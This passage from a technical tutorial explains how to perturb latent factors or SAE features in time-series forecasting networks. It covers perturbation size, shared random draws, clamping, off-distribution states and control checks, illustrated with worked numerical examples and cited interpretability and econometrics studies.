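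In a forecasting model, then, a flexible map from the internal state to "demand" or "inflation" proves little, however well it fits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests using only linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the quantity linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. A simple check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the forecaster. If the map recovers "demand" just as well from a network with random weights, its accuracy comes from its own flexibility rather than from anything the forecaster learned, and it does not justify calling the factor "demand".

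## Making the perturbation and deciding what stays fixed

Once there is a definite factor to test, the test itself takes two runs of the same trained model:

1. Run the model on a real input, and store its forecast and its internal state.
2. Choose the factor, the time at which to change it and the operation: set it to a value, add to it, scale it or ablate it.
3. Choose the size of the change in units of the factor's own variation.
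4. Rerun the model from the changed state with the same weights, input and random draws.
5. Subtract the first forecast from the second at every step ahead.

For a push of size $\delta$ on factor $i$ at time $t$, the forecast shift $h$ steps ahead is

$$\Delta_h = \hat y_{t+h}(f_t + \delta e_i;\ \omega) - \hat y_{t+h}(f_t;\ \omega)$$

where $\hat y$ is the forecast, $e_i$ again has a one in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\omega$ stands for the random draws. If the model samples many possible futures, $\Delta_h$ is the average difference over the samples.

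### Set, add, scale or ablate

In the running example, changing $f_1$ by $\delta$ shifts the next forecast by $1.9\,\delta$. The four operations produce different values of $\delta$, and for three of them $\delta$ also depends on the input. The table compares an input where $f_1 = 2$ with one where $f_1 = -1$.

| Operation on $f_1$ | Change from 2 | Forecast shift | Change from −1 | Forecast shift |
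|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 3 | +1 | +1.9 | +4 | +7.6 |
| Add 1 | +1 | +1.9 | +1 | +1.9 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | +1 | +1.9 | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| Ablate (set to 0) | −2 | −3.8 | +1 | +1.9 |

Adding changes the factor by the same amount on every input, so it suits questions about how sensitive the forecast is to the factor. Setting suits questions about a particular level, such as the factor's usual value in holiday weeks. Scaling has no effect on a factor that is at zero, as most SAE features are on most inputs. Ablation measures what the factor contributed to one forecast, but averaging the resulting shifts across inputs can mislead. The average shift over these two inputs is −0.95, although the model uses $f_1$ in the same way on both.

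One way to perturb an SAE feature is to add a multiple of its stored direction to the hidden state. Another is to change the feature's value inside the SAE and give the forecaster the SAE's reconstruction of the state. That reconstruction is only approximate, so if the unperturbed run uses the original state, the forecast shift also includes the effect of the SAE's own error.

In some models, choosing the time at which to change the factor also needs care. A transformer, the type of network behind Chronos, has a separate hidden state for each position in the input series. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) studied Chronos and MOMENT, another general-purpose time-series model. At every layer, they computed the difference between the median hidden states for artificial sine waves and those for artificial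 series without a cycle. Adding a multiple of that difference at all positions while the model processed a flat series made its output oscillate. Changing only one position did not produce the intended pattern.

### How large a push

A push of "one standard deviation" is ambiguous because it can refer to the factor or to its innovations. If the innovations in the running example have variance 1, then $f_1$ has a standard deviation of 1.67, because it accumulates past innovations. Pushing $f_1$ by 1.67, a typical amount for it to vary over a long record, shifts the next forecast by 3.17. Pushing it by 1, a typical amount for it to move unexpectedly in one step, shifts the forecast by 1.9. For an SAE feature that is nearly always zero, the overall standard deviation mostly reflects how rarely the feature is active, so its typical value when active is a better unit.

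A pair of real inputs can also supply the unit for the perturbation's size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measures the distance between language models' hidden states for a shuffled prompt and the corresponding correct prompt, then rescales the perturbation to that distance. For a forecasting model, the pair could be the same sales record with and without a trend.

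The median differences that Wiliński and colleagues used are a unit of this kind. The full difference worked well in MOMENT, but they had to scale it down to about a tenth for Chronos, so a size that works in one model may not work in another.

The perturbation is worth trying at several sizes and with both signs. In a linear model the shift is proportional to the push, so one size is enough. Gouriéroux and Lee (2023) point out in *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions and Local Projections* that the response in nonlinear models depends on how close the system already is to a tipping point and whether the push is large enough to cross it. Half the push may then produce much less than half the shift. Large pushes also risk creating a state the model has never encountered.

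### The same random draws

If a forecaster samples possible futures, two runs will differ even without a perturbation. Using the same random draws in both runs removes much of this difference. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the average difference over $M$ pairs of runs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{1}{M}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(Y^{(1)}) + \mathrm{Var}(Y^{(0)}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(0)})\Big)$$

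Here $Y^{(1)}$ is the output with the change and $Y^{(0)}$ the output without it. In the running example with unit-variance innovations, the next output has variance 5. If the innovations are drawn separately for each output, the covariance between the two outputs is zero, so 100 pairs estimate the shift of 1.9 with a standard error of 0.32. With shared draws, every pair gives exactly 1.9 because the noise cancels, though in a nonlinear model it cancels only partly.

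Reusing the random seed does not guarantee that two runs share the same draws. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the program takes the next number whenever it needs one. Buffalo and colleagues, who simulate epidemics, give the example of a vaccine with zero efficacy. The program still draws a number to check whether each vaccinated person avoids infection, so every later event gets a different number than it did in the run without the vaccine, and the two epidemics diverge.

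The same can happen in a forecaster if the perturbed run uses more or fewer draws, as it may under rejection sampling, which discards candidate values until one is acceptable. Buffalo and colleagues avoid this by computing each draw from the seed and the identity of the event. In a forecaster, that identity could be the sample number, the series and the step ahead. A push of size zero is a useful check, because any shift in the forecast then indicates a fault. The absence of a shift is weaker evidence that the setup is sound, because the draws may go out of step only when the push is non-zero.

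Chang and Kim took this precaution in the intervention test described earlier, using the same sampled path in both runs for everything except the innovation under test.

### Forecast shift and score change

Many ablation studies report how much a forecast's accuracy changed instead of where the forecast moved. For probabilistic forecasts a common measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

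$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf 1[x \ge y]\big)^2\, dx$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $x$, and $y$ is the actual outcome. The term $\mathbf 1[x \ge y]$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise, which is the $F$ of a forecaster who knew the outcome. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error. The score change is

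$$\Delta\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathrm{CRPS}(F_{\text{perturbed}}, y) - \mathrm{CRPS}(F_{\text{original}}, y)$$

The forecast shift measures how far and in which direction the forecast moves, and computing it doesn't require knowing the outcome. The score change depends on the outcome. Suppose a push moves a single-number forecast from 4.3 to 6.2. If the outcome is 5, the error grows from 0.7 to 1.2, a score change of +0.5. If the outcome is 6, the score change is −1.5. If it is 5.25, the score change is zero. The forecast shift is 1.9 in all three cases.

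A forecast's score can also change while its mean stays the same. For example, doubling the spread of a bell-shaped forecast centred on the eventual outcome doubles its CRPS.

Mishra measured the 392 ablations in Chronos by the change in CRPS. The largest increase, 38.61, came from ablating one feature in the middle of the encoder and was 30.5 times the median at that layer. These changes rank features by how much the forecasts relied on them for those data, but they do not show whether any feature raises or lowers a forecast. Because CRPS is in the units of the series, 38.61 cannot be compared directly with a result from data on another scale.

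### What happens to the other factors afterwards

When someone pushes $f_1$ from 2 to 3, $f_2$ stays at 1 at that moment. "Holding the other factors fixed" does not settle what $f_2$ does next, or whether $f_1$ is free to fall back. Three versions of a unit push give these forecast shifts:

| Version | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time push, propagated | 1.9 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
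| One-time push, $f_2$ clamped | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| Sustained push, $f_2$ responds | 2.3 | 2.45 | 2.53 |

- **Propagated:** The first shift is the 1.9 worked out earlier, 1.6 through $f_1$ and 0.3 through $f_2$. By the second step the extra unit in $f_1$ has decayed to 0.64, and $f_2$ is higher by $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.39$, so the shift is $1.28 + 0.39$.
- **Clamped:** $f_2$ follows its original path of 1.1 and then 1.03, so only the 1.6 and 1.28 remain.
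- **Sustained:** $f_1$ stays one unit above its original path at every step, which contributes 2 each time. $f_2$ adds 0.3 and then 0.45, and the total shift approaches 2.6.

The propagated version gives the model's full response to a brief change. Subtracting the clamped version leaves the part of that response that passes through $f_2$, which is 0.3 and 0.39. A sustained push is better for studying a lasting change, such as demand that stays higher.

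*Arctic Amplification of Anthropogenic Forcing* (2020) describes how to clamp a variable in a statistical climate model by adding artificial shocks that cancel its response at every step. In this example, the shocks to $f_2$ are −0.3, −0.24 and −0.19, so a test meant to perturb only $f_1$ also perturbs $f_2$ at every later step.

Cutting a link can also block a response. *Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses* (2025) contrasts two earlier studies that modified the equation for the US federal funds rate. One fixed the path of the rate, and the other removed only its direct response to the real price of oil. In the running example, clamping $f_2$ gives the same shift as cutting its link from $f_1$ in both runs. The shifts would differ if $f_1$ also affected $f_2$ through a third factor, because cutting the direct link would leave that route open. According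 to the same paper, effects measured by blocking one variable at a time need not add up to the total.

The same choice arises between the layers of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, defines a unit's direct effect as the change in output when all other units keep their values. The total effect lets later units respond, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. The two can differ because later units may counteract earlier ones. Suppose a unit adds 3 to the output and a later unit subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds. Ablating the first unit lowers the output by only 2, but with the later unit clamped it lowers the output by 3. A unit with a small total effect can therefore have a large direct effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such opposition is already at work in the intact model and that ablation merely releases it.

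Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time*, distinguish two kinds of sustained push: an additive intervention, which adds a constant to a variable's equation at every step, and a forcing intervention, which pulls the variable towards a target. Their examples are a yearly tax increase and a central bank's interest rate, respectively. In the limit of an infinitely strong pull, the variable stays exactly at the target.

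Adding 1 to the equation for $f_1$ at every step, starting at time $t$, shifts the next two forecasts by 3.9 and 5.57, and the shift eventually approaches 13. It grows because $f_1$ keeps four-fifths of the accumulated addition from one step to the next. Holding $f_1$ at 3 instead shifts the forecasts by 3.1 and 4.01, and this shift grows because $f_1$ keeps falling in the original run. "We kept the factor one unit higher" could describe either method or the one that gives 2.3 in the table, so a report of a sustained change should include the factor's path in both runs.

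### Pushing the factor or its innovation

Economists usually perturb an innovation. Gouriéroux and Lee explain that a shock cannot change the past, so it should be applied to something independent of the past. An innovation is independent in this way, but most of a persistent factor's value carries over from earlier steps. Gouriéroux and Lee also note that researchers no longer use an older definition that shocks the variable itself.

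In the original version of the running example, adding 1 to $u_1(t)$ and adding 1 to $f_1(t)$ are the same change. In the diagonal version from the previous section, adding 1 to $h_1$ alone moved the next forecast by 2.4, but adding 1 to $u_1$ raises $h_1$ by 1 and also lowers $h_2 = f_2 - f_1$ by 1. Since the output is $3h_1 + h_2$, the forecast shifts by $3 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 1.9$. Pushing the innovation therefore shifts the forecast by 1.9 in both versions, while the shift from pushing the first factor changes from 1.9 to 2.4. This helps only if the analyst has found $u_1$ itself rather than a mixture such as $v_1$.

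Perturbing a factor's innovation can show how the model would carry a surprise forward, but it requires an explicit equation for the factor's next value. An SAE feature has no such equation, so researchers have to perturb the feature itself, which can show how the rest of the network uses the feature's value.

Setting an innovation to a value is different from adding that value to it. Because innovations average zero, setting one to 3 raises it by 3 on average, but by only 2 in a run where its inferred value was already 1.

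In nonlinear models, the effect of one innovation can also depend on the others that arrive at the same time. *A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis* (2026) therefore fixes the history and averages over the other innovations. The result is an average response from that history, and the response in a particular episode may be quite different.

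### A stronger El Niño in a climate emulator

*Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) perturbs PICABU, a neural network that imitates a physics-based climate model, and lets the change propagate. PICABU compresses the climate into latent variables, each representing its own region of the map, and learns a graph that links the latents at one time step to those at the next. One latent controls the state of the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific.

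The experiment raises that latent and leaves the other latents and the graph unchanged. The raised value affects other latents at the next step through the learned links, and the decoder converts all the latents into a temperature map. Temperatures are higher globally than in the ordinary next-step prediction. The paper's interpretation is that a stronger El Niño would have made the world even warmer, "according to the learned causal model".

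Each point on the map depends directly on only one latent, so warming far from the El Niño latent's own region must have come through the learned links. The experiment therefore shows that PICABU has learned links from El Niño to temperatures elsewhere, and it shows in which direction they act.

Both maps come from PICABU, and neither is a run of a physical climate model with a warmer Pacific, so comparing them does not check those links against the climate. The paper presents the experiment as a counterpart to attribution studies, in which climate scientists do perturb the inputs of physical models. The warming is plausible, since El Niño years tend to be warm worldwide, but a network that had learned only this association could produce the same map. The comparison also covers only one step, so it does not show whether the effect would last.

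### Keeping the residuals from the original run

PICABU's experiment compares two predictions. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which proposes a way to explain the outputs of time-series models, instead changes one latent factor in a sequence that has already happened. An encoder converts the recorded series into latent values $z_{s,i}$ for each time $s$ and factor $i$. A learned function $r_i$ then recovers the residual, the part of each value that the other latents do not account for:

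$$\hat\epsilon_{s,i} = r_i(z_{s-L:s-1},\, z_s)$$

where $L$ is the number of past steps the function uses. The method sets one factor to a new value at one time and recomputes the other latent values, keeping their residuals as they were.

The looking-back calculation in the two-factor example did this with one combined surprise of 0.7 in the output, but here each factor has its own residual. If the state $(2, 1)$ was followed by $(1.9, 1.2)$, the residuals are $1.9 - 1.6 = 0.3$ for $f_1$ and $1.2 - 1.1 = 0.1$ for $f_2$. Adding them to the path that starts from $f_1 = 3$ gives the same output as before, 6.9. Keeping the residuals changes both paths equally in a linear model, so the difference between them stays the same, but it can change that difference in a nonlinear model.

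Recomputing every value exactly can be expensive, so *Beyond Sufficiency* uses a linear approximation around the original sequence. If the residual must not change, the changes in the latent values have to cancel to first order:

$$\Delta z_{s,i} \approx -\,\frac{\sum_{l,j} \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial z_{s-l,j}}\, \Delta z_{s-l,j} \;+\; \sum_{j \text{ before } i} \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial z_{s,j}}\, \Delta z_{s,j}}{\partial r_i / \partial z_{s,i}}$$

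The first sum carries changes forward from earlier steps, and the second carries them between factors within the same step, in order from causes to effects. In the running example, only the first sum applies, and it gives the correct change of 0.3 in $f_2$.

The approximation gets worse as the push grows. If $f_2$ instead depended on $0.1 f_1^2$, moving $f_1$ from 2 to 3 would raise $f_2$by 0.5, while the approximation would give 0.4. Moving $f_1$ from 2 to 5 would raise it by 2.1, while the approximation would give 1.2. These errors carry into later steps, so recomputing the path with the full model is safer for large pushes. *DoFlow* (2025) does this for observed series. It infers the noise behind the recorded values, applies the intervention and generates a new path from the same noise.

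Both methods assume that the recovered residual would have been the same under the change. Ordinary data cannot confirm this. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a simple example. Let $U$ be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the outcome of one action be $U$. The outcome of another action could be either $U$ or $1 - U$. Both actions produce evenly spread outcomes in either case, so records of separate trials look the same. But if the first action gave 0.9, the second would have given 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other.

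The paper also proves that reusing the residual is a good approximation over short steps if the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces, as a boat's engine and the current do. On four simulated systems, adding the observed residual to the model's prediction raised the explained share of variation in the true alternative outcomes from 38–46 percent to 86–96 percent. The approximation fails when the disturbance scales the action, as with a worn motor that delivers only part of any command.

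Latent factors can interact in this way too. Suppose the residual in $f_2$ is proportional to $f_1$. The residual of 0.1 when $f_1$ was 2 would have been 0.15 if $f_1$ had been 3, and the output would have been 6.95 instead of 6.9. The gap is small here, but it grows with the size of the residual and of the push.

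## Keeping the perturbed state within what the model has seen

Factors often move together in real data, so changing one while holding the others fixed can put the model in an off-distribution state, one that it never or almost never reaches on real inputs. This can happen even when the changed factor's own value is ordinary. Training rarely or never tests the network's response to such a state, so the resulting forecast may reveal little about how the model normally works.

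### Two factors that usually move together

Suppose two Gaussian factors each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the forecast is $2f_1 + f_2$. Someone raises $f_1$ from 0 to 2 and leaves $f_2$ at 0. A value of 2 is not unusual for $f_1$ alone, since about one value in twenty is at least that far from the mean. But when $f_1$ is 2, $f_2$ is usually near 1.8 and falls below 0.9 only about one time in fifty, so a value as low as 0 is even rarer. The problem is milder in the running example, where the factors have a correlation of only 0.46 with unit-variance innovations.

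The Mahalanobis distance expresses how unusual the combination is. It measures how far a state $f$ lies from the mean state $\mu$, given how the factors vary together:

$$D(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the factors. With a single factor, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With the two factors here and correlation $\rho$, it becomes

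$$D = \sqrt{\frac{f_1^2 - 2\rho f_1 f_2 + f_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

This gives $\sqrt{4/0.19} = 4.6$ for the state $(2, 0)$ and $\sqrt{0.76/0.19} = 2$ for $(2, 1.8)$. About one in seven states drawn from the Gaussian lies at least 2 from the mean, and about one in 37,000 lies at least 4.6 away.

Moving to $(2, 0)$ shifts the forecast by 4, which is the model's response to the first factor alone. Moving to $(2, 1.8)$ shifts it by 5.8, which is how much higher the forecast is, on average, when the first factor is *observed* to be 2 higher and the second is at the level that usually accompanies it. The 5.8 measures an association, like the 2.1 obtained instead of 1.9 in the running example.

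Economists often want the second kind of answer. Flament, Hurlin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Impulse Responses of Portfolio Default Probabilities*, use a response that lets the other variables' innovations move as they usually do with the one under study. If $\Sigma_u$ is the covariance matrix of the innovations and innovation $g$ equals $\delta$, the expected innovations are

$$\mathbb{E}[u_t \mid u_{g,t} = \delta] = \frac{\Sigma_u e_g}{\sigma_{gg}}\,\delta$$

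where $\sigma_{gg}$ is the variance of innovation $g$. With the covariances above and $\delta = 2$, the formula gives $(2, 1.8)$. Flament and colleagues apply it to a surprise in US geopolitical risk. To interpret the response as the effect of that surprise, they have to assume that geopolitical risk does not react to the other variables within the same quarter.

The same choice arises when researchers explain a prediction by its inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends changing an input on its own when an applicant wants to know why a model made its prediction, and accounting for correlated inputs when the aim is scientific discovery. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the first option on causal grounds, because the intervention is on the model.

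That argument is right for a perturbation test, and 4 is the number to report, but it assumes that the model's response at $(2, 0)$ is worth knowing. A linear model responds the same way everywhere, but a nonlinear network has to extrapolate there. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) illustrates this by shuffling one of two correlated inputs. The real data lie along a diagonal, but the shuffled points fill the whole square, including corners with almost no training data. Restricting the shuffle helps, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes a version that keeps the altered points in the original distribution, under an assumption about how the inputs depend on one another.

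### Most state distributions do not survive a swap

One precaution is to take the new value from a real case. Researchers who study language models do this with activation patching, which copies part of a network's state from a run on one input into a run on another. But *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) proves that copying single coordinates is rarely safe. If the real states fill a region without gaps, every swap stays inside that region only when it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

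If every swap between two real states gives another real state, the region of real states must be a box. Starting from any state, one can set the first coordinate to any value it takes in the data, then the second, and so on, so the region contains every combination of those values. A disc of radius 1 fails because swapping a coordinate between $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 0.9)$ can produce $(0.9, 0.9)$, which lies outside it. The counterpart for probabilities is that swaps between random states preserve the distribution of two factors only if the factors are independent. In the correlated example, copying $f_1 = 2$ from the ordinary state $(2, 1.8)$ into the ordinary state $(0, 0)$ gives $(2, 0)$, at a distance of 4.6.

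Where a model has explicit and independent innovations, pushing one of those avoids the difficulty, because any combination of their ordinary values can occur.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence from the natural states for three common methods. According to a later summary in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen, 2026), divergence was common with patching, SAE reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction to copy instead of using a given coordinate.

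### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A perturbed state can be far from real states without spoiling the test. Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the rest of the network. With the forecast $2f_1 + f_2$, moving from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, -2)$ puts the state at a distance of 6.7, farther than before, but doesn't change the forecast.

Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a piece of computation that real inputs leave idle. Suppose a second model forecasts

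$$2f_1 + f_2 + 10\max(0,\ f_1 - f_2 - 1.5)$$

The difference $f_1 - f_2$ has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so it exceeds 1.5 in about one state in 2,500. In all other states, the second model gives the same forecasts as the first. At $(2, 0)$, however, the difference is 2, so the extra term adds 5 and the forecast shift is 9 instead of 4. A researcher would conclude that the second model depends much more on the first factor, although the two models use it identically on nearly all real data.

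Grant and colleagues propose an additional training loss for interventions, which penalises divergence along the directions the intervention treats as causal. The loss reduced both harmless and pernicious divergence, but it does not single out the pernicious kind, and they tested it only in a few simple settings. They also leave open how to tell whether a given divergence is harmful for an arbitrary claim.

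Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen made that last problem testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and by switching them off, the researchers could tell which interventions had relied on them. They tested whether a distance measured at the place of the edit could separate successful interventions that had worked through a planted pathway from genuine successes. A score of 1 would mean perfect separation, and 0.5 would be no better than chance.

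Distances to the nearest real states and to the local surface they lie on never scored above 0.62. In one of the two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she", they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so misleading interventions tended to be closer to real states than genuine interventions were. Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a hidden pathway, while a genuine change of answer often takes a larger move. The Mahalanobis distance did better in some settings and worse than chance in others.

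A test on units later in the network worked better. It recorded each unit's range in natural runs that gave the same answer, repeated the intervention with the units clamped to those ranges, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges. It scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

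In the second model above, the test clamps the unit that computes $\max(0, f_1 - f_2 - 1.5)$. This unit is almost always zero on real inputs, and holding it at zero cuts the shift from 9 to 4. To run this test on a forecaster, one could take the natural ranges from real inputs with similar forecasts.

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of standard interventions' successes relied heavily on units outside their usual ranges. The exception was a form of DAS that Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen barred from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task showed such reliance when they excluded only a few directions. Searching for a direction with a large effect is therefore riskier than pushing a factor chosen beforehand. When hidden pathways were available in the pronoun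 task and visible in individual units, 81 to 100 percent of ordinary DAS successes depended mainly on them.

### Judging an edit by the future it produces

Another approach is to judge an edit by how the model behaves afterwards. Yang Liu and Yuming Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, did this with a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will develop. Their environment is a square arena in which two discs bounce off each other and the walls. The model updates a 192-number state at every step.

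They changed this state once, requesting a different velocity for one disc, and let the model predict the next 12 steps without new observations or further corrections. An edit had to reach the requested target, preserve whatever the request did not concern, keep the motion physically valid and be specific to the request.

Edits confined to four directions in the state met the criteria used during development for limited changes to one component of velocity. Four was the smallest number of directions tested that met them. A fitted formula used the current situation and the requested change to compute how far to move along each direction. Edits to position were not specific enough.

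These edits had two advantages over an ordinary factor perturbation, which changes one coordinate of a model trained only on historical data. Yang Liu and Yuming Chen had trained the world model on edited trajectories as well as the originals, so its training data included changed velocities. They also learned the four directions from differences between pairs of states that the model had reached.

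*Compact but Moving* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, tracked the edit through later steps. After one step, only 0.8 to 13.7 percent of the squared change in the state still lay in the original four directions. The model's dynamics had moved the rest into other directions, which varied with the trajectory. Clamping the state outside those four directions to its original path would therefore have removed most of the edit almost at once. For this model, "the rest preserved" can describe the predicted motion of the discs, but not the rest of the internal state.

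### Checks before trusting the shift

The first check is to compare the perturbed state with real ones. An analyst can compute its Mahalanobis distance or its distance to the nearest real states, and see where that falls among the same distances for held-out real inputs. The comparison should also include the unperturbed state's distance, since some inputs are unusual to begin with.

A fixed cut-off is a poor substitute. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, flags any patched state with $D > 2$ by default. Even with two Gaussian factors, this would flag one real state in seven. A hidden state in the large version of Chronos has 1,024 dimensions. With that many Gaussian factors, a typical real state has a distance of about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, so the rule would flag nearly every real state. The library then labels a flagged change "pernicious" if its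 effect reaches a tenth of the original difference in output, but a large effect may be genuine, as with the shift of 4 in the linear model. A Gaussian also describes SAE features badly, because they are mostly zero. For these, it is more useful to count the real inputs on which the same features are active together.

How small a push must be depends on how much the factor varies when the others are held fixed. In the correlated example, $f_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 overall but only $\sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.44$ among states with $f_2 = 0$. A push of 0.87 is therefore about two of these smaller standard deviations, and it takes the state from $(0, 0)$ to a distance of 2. More generally, one can regress the factor on all the others and use the standard deviation of the residual as the unit for the push.

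Small steps also make the result depend less on the other factors' values. In the second model, raising $f_1$ from 0 to 2 shifts the forecast by 9 if $f_2$ is 0, but by 4 if $f_2$ is 1.8. Raising $f_1$ by only 1 shifts it by 2 in both cases. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that for smooth networks this kind of discrepancy has an upper limit, which is lower when the changes are smaller and the later computation is less curved. They compared copying an altered component into the original run with copying the original component into the altered run. When the two prompts were nearly identical, both methods ranked GPT-2's components almost alike (rank correlation 0.996). With less similar prompts in a larger version of GPT-2, the correlation fell to 0.15.

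A result from small edits may not hold for large ones. In their follow-up, Yuming Chen and Yang Liu used a linear approximation to predict which of 52 directions would affect the world model's forecast most. For edits a tenth of the full size, the predicted ranking was almost perfect. But when they used the approximation at the unedited state to predict the effect of the full edit, the typical error was between 19 and 116 percent of the actual change, depending on the training run and kind of trajectory.

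Plotting the forecast shift against the size of the push gives a dose-response curve, which shows where the behaviour changes. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the two models give:

| Push on $f_1$ | Mahalanobis distance | Shift, linear model | Shift, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 5.7 | 5 | 15 |

The second model's curve bends sharply after 1.5, where the hidden term switches on. A researcher who tried only a push of 2 could not see this. A push of −2 gives −4 in both models, so the bend occurs only for positive pushes.

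A bend is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove that the state has left the familiar range. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies steering, which means pushing on a language model's hidden states. It proves for a simplified model that as the push grows, the probability of most words rises, peaks and then falls. The curve bends even though the last stage is linear up to the conversion into probabilities, because the probabilities must sum to 1. A forecaster that assigns probabilities to bins, as Chronos does, could produce such a curve for the same reason. It helps to plot the forecast's general quality next to the effect. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the intended trait peaked at moderate strengths while the text's coherence fell steadily, so the strongest pushes damaged the output without strengthening the trait further.

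Sometimes only perturbations much larger than natural changes have a substantial effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports that, in two language models, steering vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change produced 54 and 82 percent of the reference effect, respectively. Vectors of natural size did very little. If a forecast shifts only under perturbations this large, the factor can be used to control the forecast, but there is little evidence that the model uses it that way on its own.

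Donor values from real cases are still useful if the donor resembles the recipient in its other factors. To test $f_1$ at $f_2 = 0$, one can look for real inputs with $f_2$ near 0 and a higher $f_1$. If there are none, the data contain no example of the change under test. Another option is to copy the donor's entire state, which the model does reach on a real input. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this full copy as a reference for any partial copy, and show that a partial copy can have a larger effect. In one movie-review task, copying a single learned direction moved a language model's answer three times as far as copying the entire state.

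If the forecast were $2f_1 - f_2$, copying all of $(2, 1.8)$ into $(0, 0)$ would shift it by 2.2, and copying only $f_1$ would shift it by 4. The partial copy causes a larger shift because it leaves out the second factor, which would lower the forecast by 1.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, a partial copy can shift the forecast more than a full copy only when the omitted part would shift it in the opposite direction. The larger shift is therefore not evidence that the partial copy isolates a concept more cleanly.

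One can also move the state along the curved surface on which the real states lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that this gives more natural outputs than moving in a straight line. But this path also changes other factors, so its result is closer in kind to the 5.8 than to the 4.

Even when the perturbed state stays within the range the model has seen, the forecast shift may not be specific to the factor, so the test also needs control perturbations of the same size in random directions.

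### What an unnatural state can still show

Some researchers object to treating these effects as errors. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) began the dispute by showing that an intervention can produce the expected answer through a dormant pathway. Its toy network copies the input $x$ to the output through three hidden units. The first and third equal $x$, the second is always zero, and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. For $x = 1$, the state is $(1, 0, 1)$. Copying in the state for $x = 5$ along the direction that mixes the first two units equally changes it to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then 5, as expected, but the change comes from the second unit, which no real input activates.

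Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks work. They also found that a correct explanation can fail the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that the output layer ignores and checks whether the effect survives. The third unit does carry the number, but only 20 percent of the effect survives the test.

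The flaw in that test is real, but it does not make the second unit part of the network's normal computation. The state $(3, 2, 1)$ shows that the output layer would respond to the second unit if anything activated it. According to Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen, unnatural activity undermines a claim about the mechanism a model normally uses, but may be acceptable for a claim that changing some part of the state is enough to control the output.

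Perturbing one factor alone also matters in forecasting because factors that moved together for years can stop doing so. If the first factor rose by 2 in a month and the second factor did not move, the second model's forecast would shift by exactly 9, even though 9 is the wrong figure for how that model ordinarily uses its first factor.

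## Choosing a baseline and controls for the forecast shift

A forecast shift is the difference between two runs, so we can attribute it to a factor only if the runs differ in nothing else. With an SAE, it is easy to introduce another difference by accident. Even if only the factor differs, an equally large change elsewhere in the state might have moved the forecast just as far, and only a control can rule that out.

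### The SAE's own error

Suppose the state in the running example is $(2, 1)$ and the SAE's approximate reconstruction of it is $(1.8, 0.9)$. The next forecast is $1.9 f_1 + 0.5 f_2$, so the original state gives 4.3 and the reconstruction gives 3.87. Replacing the state with its reconstruction therefore shifts the forecast by −0.43, even with no feature edited.

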